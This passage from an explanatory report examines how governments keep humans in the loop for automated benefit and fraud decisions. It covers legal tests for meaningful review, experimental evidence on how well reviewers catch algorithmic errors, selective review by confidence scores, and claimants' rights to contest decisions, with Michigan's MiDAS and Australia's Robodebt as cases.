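- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person has to do this for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. The organisation should record what the person did.

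The list does not mention how long a review should take, but an official without enough time cannot do most of what is on it. In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Tom Crick, a British government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, says reviewers need permission and practical power to act within the time available. Crick builds on *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), in which Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Together these sources suggest testing whether reviewers have authority, competence, information, time and real influence on the outcome.

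An official who signs 200 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has an average of two and a quarter minutes for each. That may be enough to compare one payslip with an income limit, but it is hardly enough to read a medical report. The official could also spend 15 seconds on each of 180 claims and 20 minutes on each of the other 20 within the same day. Those 20 claimants would get meaningful human involvement, but the other 180 decisions would probably be solely automated, even though the official signed them.

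In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager concentrates on candidates whom a tool has rated green and only glances at those rated red before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager could open every candidate's answers and had been trained to review all the scores. A benefits official short of time might similarly skim the refusals that the system presents as obvious and miss errors among them.

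An official who sees only the score has too little information for their involvement to count, however much authority and time they have. Suppose the screen shows that a claimant scored 38 and the pass mark is 50. The official may be free to reject the recommendation but has no basis for a different view, so overriding it would be a guess and confirming it would add nothing. Access to the file would help only if the official read it, as the recruitment case shows.

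Human involvement most clearly counts when an official reads the file and records a decision before seeing the system's recommendation, which then serves as a second opinion. Even then, the official's influence can disappear if they change the decision after seeing the recommendation. Suppose the official decides to approve a claim, then switches to refusal because the system recommends it. If the recommendation drew attention to earnings the official had overlooked, the official has still exercised judgement. If the official switched because disagreeing with the system requires a manager's signature, the software in effect decided the claim. An agency that records both decisions can at least find out how often officials switch and ask them why. The arrangement saves little time, though, and an official who decides independently can still be wrong.

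### How a reviewer can remove the safeguards

A decision with only a token human reviewer is still solely automated in law, so the safeguards still apply. But the organisation is the first to judge whether its reviewers count, and it has an interest in finding that they do. The ICO found that most of the employers it looked at thought they were using their tools for decision support, while the evidence indicated that the tools were making solely automated decisions. A benefits agency that made the same mistake would not tell claimants that software had decided their claims, and few would discover their rights.

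An official can pass all of these tests and still miss most errors, because the tests concern how the official takes part. If officials at the benefits agency read every recommended refusal and overturn 10% of the 3,000 wrong ones, they correct 300, and the other 2,700 wrongly refused claimants have no rights under Article 22C.

Now suppose the software refuses claims alone, with the safeguards in place. If 20% of the wrongly refused claimants ask for human intervention, and reviewers with fresh evidence correct 80% of those cases, the agency corrects 480:

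3,000 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 480.

With these invented rates, full automation corrects more errors, and officials probably read far fewer files. But if fewer than one in eight of the people wrongly refused ask for a review, prior review corrects more errors, and does so before anyone loses money. In both cases, claimants may have an ordinary right of appeal under benefits law, which would make the loss of Article 22C less serious for them than for a job applicant.

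The agency could offer both prior review and the safeguards, but British data protection law gives it little reason to. Canada's directive avoids this problem because it also covers decision support. If everyone refused with a system's help could get information and a review, an agency would gain nothing by adding a token reviewer.

### The duty to inquire

English common law may fill part of this gap. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that a public authority relying on an AI recommendation must find out whether the system is fit to rely on. The argument is based on the Tameside duty, named after a 1970s dispute over schools. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them, partly because teachers were threatening not to help select pupils. But the secretary had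 not established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the secretary had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

Huq applies the second part to software. An authority remains legally responsible for a decision when AI assists an official, so it still needs an adequate basis for it. If the authority relies substantially on a recommendation, it may need information about the system's suitability and reliability as much as it needs the facts of the claim. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. The duty applies even when an official's involvement is meaningful, in which case the safeguards of Article 22C do not apply.

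For the benefits agency, this could mean testing the system on its own claimants before officials use it to refuse anyone. If many claimants have irregular earnings, the agency would struggle to defend relying on a tool that nobody had tested on such people.

The weakness is that courts leave it mainly to the authority to decide what to investigate and how far. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court explained that a judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. An agency might therefore satisfy a court by reading a supplier's test results from another country, even if a week's work would have shown that one in ten of its own refusals was wrong.

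Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because the more an authority relies on the system, the more it needs to know to act rationally. That may be right for an agency that has made no inquiries, but it helps less against one that has made poor ones. In either case, a claimant must know that the agency used AI and bring a claim for judicial review, normally within three months. Huq's argument gives agencies a good reason to test their systems, but it does not replace the right to information and a review.

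### Whether the decision needs judgement

Germany and Finland also consider whether a decision involves discretion. Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, added in 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means the authority may choose between outcomes even when the legal conditions are met, as when it "may" make a hardship payment. A margin of assessment is the freedom to judge, with limited court review, whether an open-ended condition is met, as in marking an examination. A fixed fee based on the size of a property involves neither.

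An official could sign a discretionary decision to keep it outside section 35a, so token review remains possible. But under German law, a complete failure to exercise discretion is itself an error, and a court can annul the decision. An official who copied a recommendation without weighing anything would therefore risk having the decision annulled, whether or not data protection law classed it as automated.

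Most German social benefits come under a separate provision, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. It allows fully automated decisions when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, but requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. For example, a claimant who explains that a large payment was compensation for an injury should not lose a benefit just because the form has no box for that information.

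Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, are more detailed. Under its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may automate a decision if nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The software must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance, which excludes a machine-learning model that derives its criteria from past cases. The authority must tell the person that it decided the matter automatically. Unless the decision grants what the person asked for, the person must also be able to request a free reconsideration, which the authority may not automate.

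A Finnish version of the benefits agency could have an official decide whether a hospital stay was a good reason for missing an appointment, because that question needs judgement. The software could then calculate the payment without anyone having to countersign it.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, by contrast, software that only applies a simple rule set by a person may not be making a decision. A claimant excluded by a fixed income limit could then fall outside Article 22C, but in Finland could ask a human to reconsider. The Finnish rule is better for the claimant because a system can apply a clear rule to the wrong facts.

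A decision that involves no discretion can still be wrong, since officials can mistype an income limit and software can misread a payslip. It can also be unclear whether a decision involves discretion, because even "income" may need interpretation when a claimant's earnings change every week. An agency using the Finnish approach would still need to check its rules and data and give its software a way to pass unusual cases to an official.

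## How well human reviewers catch errors

Rules that put a person in each decision assume that the person will notice and correct the system's errors. The legal tests of meaningful involvement do not check whether this happens. Experiments have tested the assumption, and a fraud scandal in Michigan provides some evidence from real claimants. Reviewers usually catch some errors but rarely all of them, and they also overturn some correct outputs.

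### Green's argument

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". By human oversight Green means a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so the argument does not apply to audits or monitoring. It goes roughly like this:

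1. Governments allow algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees each one.
2. The condition protects people only if the overseer can correct the algorithm's errors, biases and rigidity.
3. Most research finds that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore creates false confidence in flawed algorithms. It also shifts blame from the leaders and suppliers responsible for the system to the officials who use it.
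5. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get approval through a public, democratic review.

The second premise leaves out the other roles a person can play, such as explaining a refusal or listening to a claimant. But it is fair to apply it to rules that governments defend as quality control, and most of these documents present the rules that way.

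The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Green cites London police, who judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges depart from algorithmic advice more readily, but often to detain defendants the algorithm recommended releasing. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

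Much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check when making the decision. By contrast, an official who suspects that a system has misread a payslip can look at the payslip. Green's evidence is therefore weaker for services where the answer is in the file. Green also acknowledges contrary evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff who screen reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a risk-scoring tool.

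For the fourth premise, Green describes a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a reoffending score in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score that may not change any sentence has no purpose. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. These cases show that leaders use human oversight as a defence, but not how often. An agency could require human review and still test its software properly, which is close to what Green recommends.

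### Experiments before 2025

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

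| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people alone were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows are the most useful for an agency. Giving officials the system's advice should improve their decisions if they are already better than the system. But when the system is better, letting an official make the final decision tends to produce worse results than using the system alone.

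Two of the pooled results came from researchers who used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI.

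This is a problem for human-in-the-loop rules, because agencies often justify adopting a system by saying it is more accurate than their staff. But an agency may care more about some errors than others, so a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy could still be worth having if they prevent wrong refusals while allowing a few more wrong approvals. The results also varied widely between experiments, many of which used students or online workers instead of officials. All of the experiments predate the language models that public bodies use today.

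The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, asked the narrower question of whether human overseers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany between June and August 2023. Each professional chose from 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay money, so the researchers knew how well each had performed. The researchers paid each professional according to how well an applicant they chose had performed.

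The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 decided without AI. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" system that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory system they discriminated against women and Italians. Their own preferences affected their choices to the same extent in all three groups. In its account of the study, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

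The professionals often rejected the system's advice, though. Even when it gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a system's advice even when following it would give better results. The professionals therefore lost most of the system's accuracy and still took on some of its bias. These findings call for caution because most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the system, even the discriminatory one, which gave them a financial reason to accept its bias. Public officials get no such bonus but may feel similar pressure from targets. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

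### Advice from language models

The older results may not apply to newer systems, which make different mistakes and present their advice differently. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked whether cases met several legal requirements before a court could rule against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. It compared unassisted reviewers, an AI assistant alone, and reviewers who used the assistant.

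The assistant was more accurate than the unassisted reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who used the assistant generally did better than both, although the earlier experiments suggested that adding a person would make the results worse than the assistant's own. These reviewers caught most of the incorrect recommendations, and they lost less by accepting the rest than they gained by accepting correct ones they would otherwise have missed.

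This result is encouraging for a benefits agency because checking documents against legal requirements is closer to an official's work than predicting who will win a trust game. The assistant gave a recommendation on each requirement, which may have made its errors easier to find than errors in an overall score. But catching most errors still leaves some people with wrong decisions, and a single experiment cannot show how the same reviewers would perform after a year of routine cases. It also provides little evidence about tools that summarise a file, like the Home Office's asylum tool, if the official does not read the original.

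### Michigan's fraud findings

The best-known figures from a live public service come from MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used between October 2013 and August 2015. The 93% error rate for its computer-only findings comes from a first review of more than 20,000 cases, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. The agency later published fuller results, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

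| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Investigators may well have helped, but the agency did not say how it chose which cases to refer. If it sent investigators the cases with the strongest evidence of fraud, fewer of those findings would have been wrong even without their involvement. The review also left out 4,955 cases that the appeals process had already resolved.

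Even on the most favourable reading, more than four in ten findings that had gone to an investigator were reversed on review. The agency's earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and concluded that the person had been working while claiming benefits. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost their job and claimed, averaging makes it look as though they earned $500 every week, including the weeks without work.

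The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. Until then, an investigator who followed it carefully would have repeated the computer's mistake, so inattention was not the main problem. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and got new information, and 7.5% came from information that arrived after the original decision. In 5%, there had been no overpayment, which a careful check might have revealed.

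A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency reversed wage-averaging cases unless the employer provided a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get. In the final review, it found that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits but should not have faced a fraud penalty.

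### Why reviewers go wrong

Automation bias, or accepting an output mainly because a system produced it, leads to two kinds of error. An official may follow a recommendation despite evidence against it, for example by confirming a refusal when the payslip in the file shows that the claimant qualifies. They may also miss a problem because the system raised no alert, such as a missing document in a claim they approve.

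Wrong suggestions from AI can mislead experts too. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

People do not always defer to software. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants thought the prediction came from an algorithm, and others thought it came from a human expert. Two experiments found no sign that people followed the algorithm more than the expert, though they could still have deferred too much to both.

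The second experiment found selective adherence, meaning that people accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence. The researchers suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Such alertness may not last.

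Selective adherence matters because a reasonable overall override rate can conceal it. Suppose officials at the benefits agency overturn 6% of refusals overall, but 8% for one ethnic group and 3% for another, although the system treats both groups alike. The officials are correcting errors more often for the first group.

Disagreeing with a system usually takes more effort than agreeing with it. An official can confirm a refusal with a click, but may have to find the error, write down their reasons and persuade a supervisor to overturn it. The EDPS notes that officials may also hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. An official who agrees with a system that everyone else uses is unlikely to be blamed if it turns out to be wrong.

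Heavy workloads make it harder for reviewers to catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes in its research review that complex tasks and time pressure can increase people's reliance on a system, while having to answer to others for their decisions can reduce it. If a backlog cuts the time for each file from 20 minutes to five, officials are likely to save time on the files that look routine, as wrong refusals often do.

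Errors become harder to catch as they become rarer. An official who spends 20 minutes on each file reads about 22 a day. At the benefits agency, where one refusal in ten is wrong, the official sees about two wrong refusals a day. If an update cut the error rate to one in 200, they would see one about every nine working days. After so many correct refusals, they are likely to expect the next one to be correct too. Officials who rarely decide claims themselves may also lose the skill to spot a wrong refusal. Making the system more accurate can therefore make reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain, although fewer claimants need a correction.

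### What reviewing every refusal would achieve

Suppose the benefits agency has an official read each of its 30,000 recommended refusals before it takes effect. At 20 minutes each, this takes 10,000 hours a year, the work of roughly six full-time officials.

Of the 30,000 refusals, 3,000 are wrong. If the officials catch 60% of these, they correct 1,800 and leave 1,200. Suppose they also overturn 2% of the 27,000 correct refusals. That adds 540 wrong approvals:

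27,000 × 0.02 = 540.

Errors among these claims fall from 3,000 to 1,740. Each corrected refusal takes officials about five and a half hours, which is probably worthwhile if the claimant would otherwise have lost several months of rent money.

The result depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. If only 1% of the refusals were wrong, the same officials would correct 180 errors and introduce 594 new ones. At these catch and mistake rates, review adds more errors than it removes when fewer than about 3.2% of refusals are wrong. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, although they are not. If a wrong refusal does five times as much harm as a wrong approval, review is worthwhile when more than about 0.7% of refusals are wrong, leaving aside the cost of the officials' time.

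To tell whether prior review helps, an agency therefore needs to know how often the system is wrong, how many of those errors its officials catch, and how many correct outputs they overturn. It can estimate the first by having experts decide an audit sample afresh, and the other two by comparing the experts' decisions with what officials did in the same cases. Many agencies record only how often officials disagree with the system, which does not distinguish the 1,800 good corrections from the 540 bad ones.

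### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

Selective review is cheaper because officials read only the cases where the system's output is least certain. Many systems can produce a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely an output is to be right. The agency picks a threshold, sends cases that score below it to an official and lets the other outputs take effect automatically.

Suppose the agency sends its officials the 6,000 refusals with the lowest scores. If the scores are informative, those cases might include 1,800 of the 3,000 wrong refusals. If the scores are useless, they would include only 600, the same proportion as in any other group of refusals. Assuming that officials perform as before, the results would be:

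| Arrangement | Hours | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals left | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 30,000 | 10,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 540 |
| Review 6,000, informative scores | 2,000 | 1,080 | 1,920 | 84 |
| Review 6,000, useless scores | 2,000 | 360 | 2,640 | 108 |

With informative scores, officials correct 60% as many errors in a fifth of the time. They might do better than the table suggests, because they would know these cases need care and would find errors more often. But cases that are difficult for the system may also be difficult for people.

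Selective review misses errors that the system makes with high confidence. If the system misreads a monthly payslip as a weekly one, the claimant's income will appear to be far above the limit. The system may then give the refusal a very high confidence score because the case does not look borderline. That refusal, and every other one based on the same misreading, takes effect without anyone reading the file. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will pass unusual cases to people, since systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond their capabilities. Even a system that detects uncertainty needs an explicit mechanism for passing the case to a person.

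*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much selective review can depend on technical choices. Yorke used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with human coders' labels. The study tested eight versions of the set-up, which varied in such things as whether the model was given examples or wrote out its reasoning first. All eight agreed with the human coders on 68% to 70% of questions.

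Yorke then applied the same rule to each version, flagging any output with a score below 0.99 for human review. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the version. If an agency planned its staffing around one version, a small change to the instructions could leave it with far too many reviewers or far too few.

In the default version, the rule flagged 36% of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. The scores were therefore useful. But even if reviewers had corrected every flagged error, about a third of all the errors would have remained, because they had scores above the threshold:

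(0.64 × 0.164) ÷ 0.304 ≈ 35%.

When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, almost the same as the overall 68.5%. About 98% of the errors would not have reached a reviewer. Yorke cautions that the software may have taken the confidence score from text before the final answer, so the score may not have measured the model's confidence in that answer. An agency that made the same mistake would have a review process that appeared to work but caught almost no errors.

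Another way to find doubtful cases is to run several versions of a system and have a person review the cases on which they disagree. This would also miss errors that the versions share. In Yorke's experiment, all eight versions agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label for 191 questions. The coders may have been wrong on some of these, but agreement between versions of one model is weak evidence that their shared label is right.

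These results come from one older model, a sorting task and a particular way of extracting scores, and no human reviewers took part. Newer models may have better scores. An agency can check its own model's scores by reassessing a random sample of high-confidence refusals. If 8% of them are wrong, compared with 10% of all refusals, the scores are little help in finding errors.

Factual checks can also catch cases that a confidence score misses. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an official when income records conflict with what a claimant declared. Such a rule could catch the misread payslip even if the confidence score was high, provided the claimant had declared the right amount.

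### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some experimental evidence supports having officials decide before they see the recommendation. Green cites studies in which people used an algorithm's advice better after making a preliminary decision of their own. This approach addresses automation bias because the official has to read the file before there is a recommendation to defer to. It saves little time, so an agency may want to reserve it for adverse decisions or a random share of cases.

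The evidence for training is more limited. According to Green, training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, even when people are explicitly told to check the system's output.

Explanations of AI advice have helped less than their popularity suggests. Green cites experiments in which they did not help people use algorithmic advice, and others in which they increased trust in advice that was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. The EDPS still recommends giving officials both. Explanations may be useful for other purposes, such as telling a claimant why the agency refused the claim, but an agency should not count on them to make its reviewers more accurate.

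Dividing the work between people and software is promising but has had little testing. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled assigned each side separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better on average than either alone (g = 0.22), but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out that it did worse. Finland uses a version of this approach, in which an official judges the parts of a case that need discretion and software handles the rest.

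Some agencies require officials to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval before overriding a system. Green lists this as a measure that still needs evaluation. The requirement could prevent some of the 540 bad overrides at the benefits agency, but it also makes overriding more work and could discourage some of the 1,800 good ones. Requiring reasons for a random sample of confirmations too would spread the burden more evenly between overriding and confirming.

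None of the experiments described here tested planted errors or second reviewers, so for this purpose both are only recommendations. The agency would plant errors by adding refusals it knows are wrong to the officials' queue, then withdrawing them before any letter goes out. If officials caught 60 out of 100, the agency could estimate their catch rate at 60%. Officials would also have more reason to stay alert. The estimate would be too high if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

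A second reviewer could read the 27,660 refusals that the first one confirmed. If the second also caught 60% of the remaining errors, they would correct another 720 and leave 480. This would take about 9,200 more hours and add about 530 wrong approvals. The estimate assumes that the errors the first reviewer missed are no harder for the second to catch than any others. In practice both would probably miss many of the same errors, especially if they saw the same recommendation or followed the same faulty rule. In Michigan, a second investigator who also averaged wages over the quarter would have confirmed most of the findings that the agency later had to reverse.

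## What it takes to contest a decision

Even if officials at the benefits agency reviewed every refusal and caught 60% of the errors, 1,200 people would still lose money they were owed. They would get it only if someone noticed the error later, most likely the claimant. Some governments rely heavily on claimants to do this, offering a right of appeal instead of having an official check each case. How many errors appeals correct depends on what claimants can find out and prove, and on how long they can manage without the money.

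### Contesting a decision and understanding it

Suppose an agency refuses a claim because its software read a monthly payslip as a weekly one. If the agency explains the decision, the claimant learns that it thinks their income is over the limit. If it offers algorithmic recourse, a computer science term for telling people what to change to get a different result, the claimant learns that they would have to earn less. Neither corrects the error. To contest the decision, the claimant has to show that the payslip was monthly and get someone to change the result. They can do this through a formal appeal to a tribunal, but a telephone call is enough if the official who answers can correct the record.

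*Conceptualising contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) studied responses to Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. Respondents disagreed about what contestability meant and what it should include, but they generally saw it as a protection for individuals, much like being able to challenge a human official.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines contesting a decision more narrowly and precisely, by distinguishing it from seeking recourse. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct and asks how to change their circumstances. Someone contesting it thinks it may be wrong and needs evidence to overturn it. The paper argues that the usual methods of explaining AI provide little such evidence. One popular method finds the smallest change that would have reversed the result. It might show a claimant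 that they would have qualified with $5 less in weekly income. This doesn't show that the decision was wrong, because any income limit separates people who are nearly alike. Even if two such people should get the same result, the comparison shows only that the system is wrong about one of them, who may not be this claimant.

The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that should lead an agency to change its decision:

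- wrong information about the person, such as the misread payslip, if the right information would change the result
- relevant facts that the system did not consider, such as a bank deposit that the claimant was holding for a relative
- disagreement about the person among models that are equally good overall.

The last of these needs some arithmetic. Suppose the agency could have trained 100 equally good models on the same data, and 70 of them would refuse this claimant while 30 would approve. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 models have it wrong. The smaller share is therefore a lower bound on the chance that a model picked at random misjudges this person:

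min(0.70, 0.30) = 0.30.

The 70 models may still be right, so this seems a good reason for an official to read the file but a weak reason to approve the claim without reading it. It also doesn't help in contesting decisions by software that follows fixed rules, where wrong or missing facts matter most.

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want correct decisions, and leave open what happens when that assumption fails. An agency under pressure to cut spending may have little interest in finding the claims it wrongly refused. Claimants then need enforceable rights as well as good evidence.

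### From notice to correction

A claimant first needs to know that software took part in the decision. Otherwise, someone whose payslip the software misread may assume that an official has looked at it and that the rules are against them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability*, guidance for Australian federal agencies, recommends telling people when AI materially influenced an action that significantly affects them, even if the system only made a recommendation to an official. The notice should also say how to challenge the action.

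An agency may have a duty to give notice that the claimant cannot enforce. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes duties that bind an agency from rights that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it also states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to notify someone, its managers can object, but the framework gives that person no claim against the agency.

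The claimant also needs reasons specific enough to dispute, such as "we counted $1,500 a week from your March payslip" rather than "your income is too high". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

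The Court's example of an adequate explanation resembles the kind that Freiesleben and colleagues find too weak. It may be more useful than they allow if it also includes the figure the system used, because the claimant can then spot an error in it. Access to the data is a separate need, because without it an agency can give a clear explanation based on a false record and nobody outside will know. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people try other inputs to see whether a correction changes the result. Agencies may fear that this would help cheats. That concern is reasonable for fraud detection, but weak for an income limit that is already public.

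Contesting a decision must be free and accessible, or mainly people with money, a telephone and time will be able to do it. The claimant also needs a reviewer who can consider new evidence and make a fresh decision. If the software misreads a payslip and the procedure is to trust the software, a reviewer who only checks whether the first official followed the procedure will uphold the refusal.

The deadline for a challenge must give claimants enough time to gather documents, and the agency needs a deadline for answering so that it can't defeat a good challenge by leaving it unanswered. Claimants also need protection while they wait, because otherwise they can lose their home before winning the appeal. An agency can keep paying an existing benefit, suspend the collection of a disputed debt or make a provisional payment. Claimants should choose whether to accept this protection, since they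 may have to repay any money they received if they lose. Neither the Australian guidance nor the AI Act's right to an explanation requires an agency to suspend a decision during a challenge.

A remedy has to do more than reverse one decision. The claimant may need arrears, a refund or the removal of a penalty, and the agency must correct the record that caused the error, or the next check may produce another refusal. The agency should then look for others affected by the same error, because if the software misread the payslips of 200 claimants, one successful challenge does not help the other 199. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) calls for published timelines, proper access for reviewers, and remedies that fix "both outcomes and rules".

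Some of these needs affect how an agency builds its software. For example, an agency cannot show a claimant the inputs behind a refusal if it never stored them. Marco Almada argued in 2019 for "contestability by design", which means planning for challenges from the start instead of adding a complaints process at the end.

Existing rules cover different parts of the sequence:

| Rules | Notice | Explanation | Challenge |
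|---|---|---|---|
| Australian guidance (advisory) | When AI materially influenced the action | Existing rights to reasons continue | Timely opportunity; AI use must not reduce review rights |
| Canada's directive (federal departments) | Before the decision, with details set by impact level | How and why the system's decision was made | Departments must tell people what recourse they have |
| M-25-21 (US federal agencies) | Not a minimum practice | Not a minimum practice | Timely human review and appeal, where appropriate |
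| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | People must learn that such a system is used in decisions about them | Article 86: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Article 86 creates no appeal |

The American and European gaps are almost opposites. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, a 2024 federal memorandum required notice, but its 2025 replacement, M-25-21, dropped that requirement. An American may therefore be able to appeal a decision without learning that AI was involved. Article 86 lets a European learn what the system did but provides no way to change the result. Data protection law gives a right to contest solely automated decisions, though *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) calls that right "barely articulated".

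### Robodebt: disproving a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme put the burden of proof on the claimant. The Department of Human Services began piloting it in April 2015 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The software spread annual income figures from the tax office evenly across the year and compared them with the income people had declared each fortnight. Someone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could therefore appear to owe money even if they had declared everything correctly. Michigan's agency made the same mistake when it averaged wages over a quarter.

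Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the royal commission into the scheme, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that income averaging assumed stable earnings all year. This assumption was particularly inaccurate for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Before Robodebt, the department examined files and asked employers for information before deciding that a debt existed. Under Robodebt, it gave people an income figure and left them to contradict it. Those who did not faced an automatic debt and possibly a 10% penalty, according to royal commission text republished by Self-Employed Australia. People who contested the figure often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice,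 requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have compelled others to produce those documents. Someone whose former employer had closed might have had no way to prove what they had earned.

The scheme raised about A$1.73 billion in debts against some 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. It pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission.

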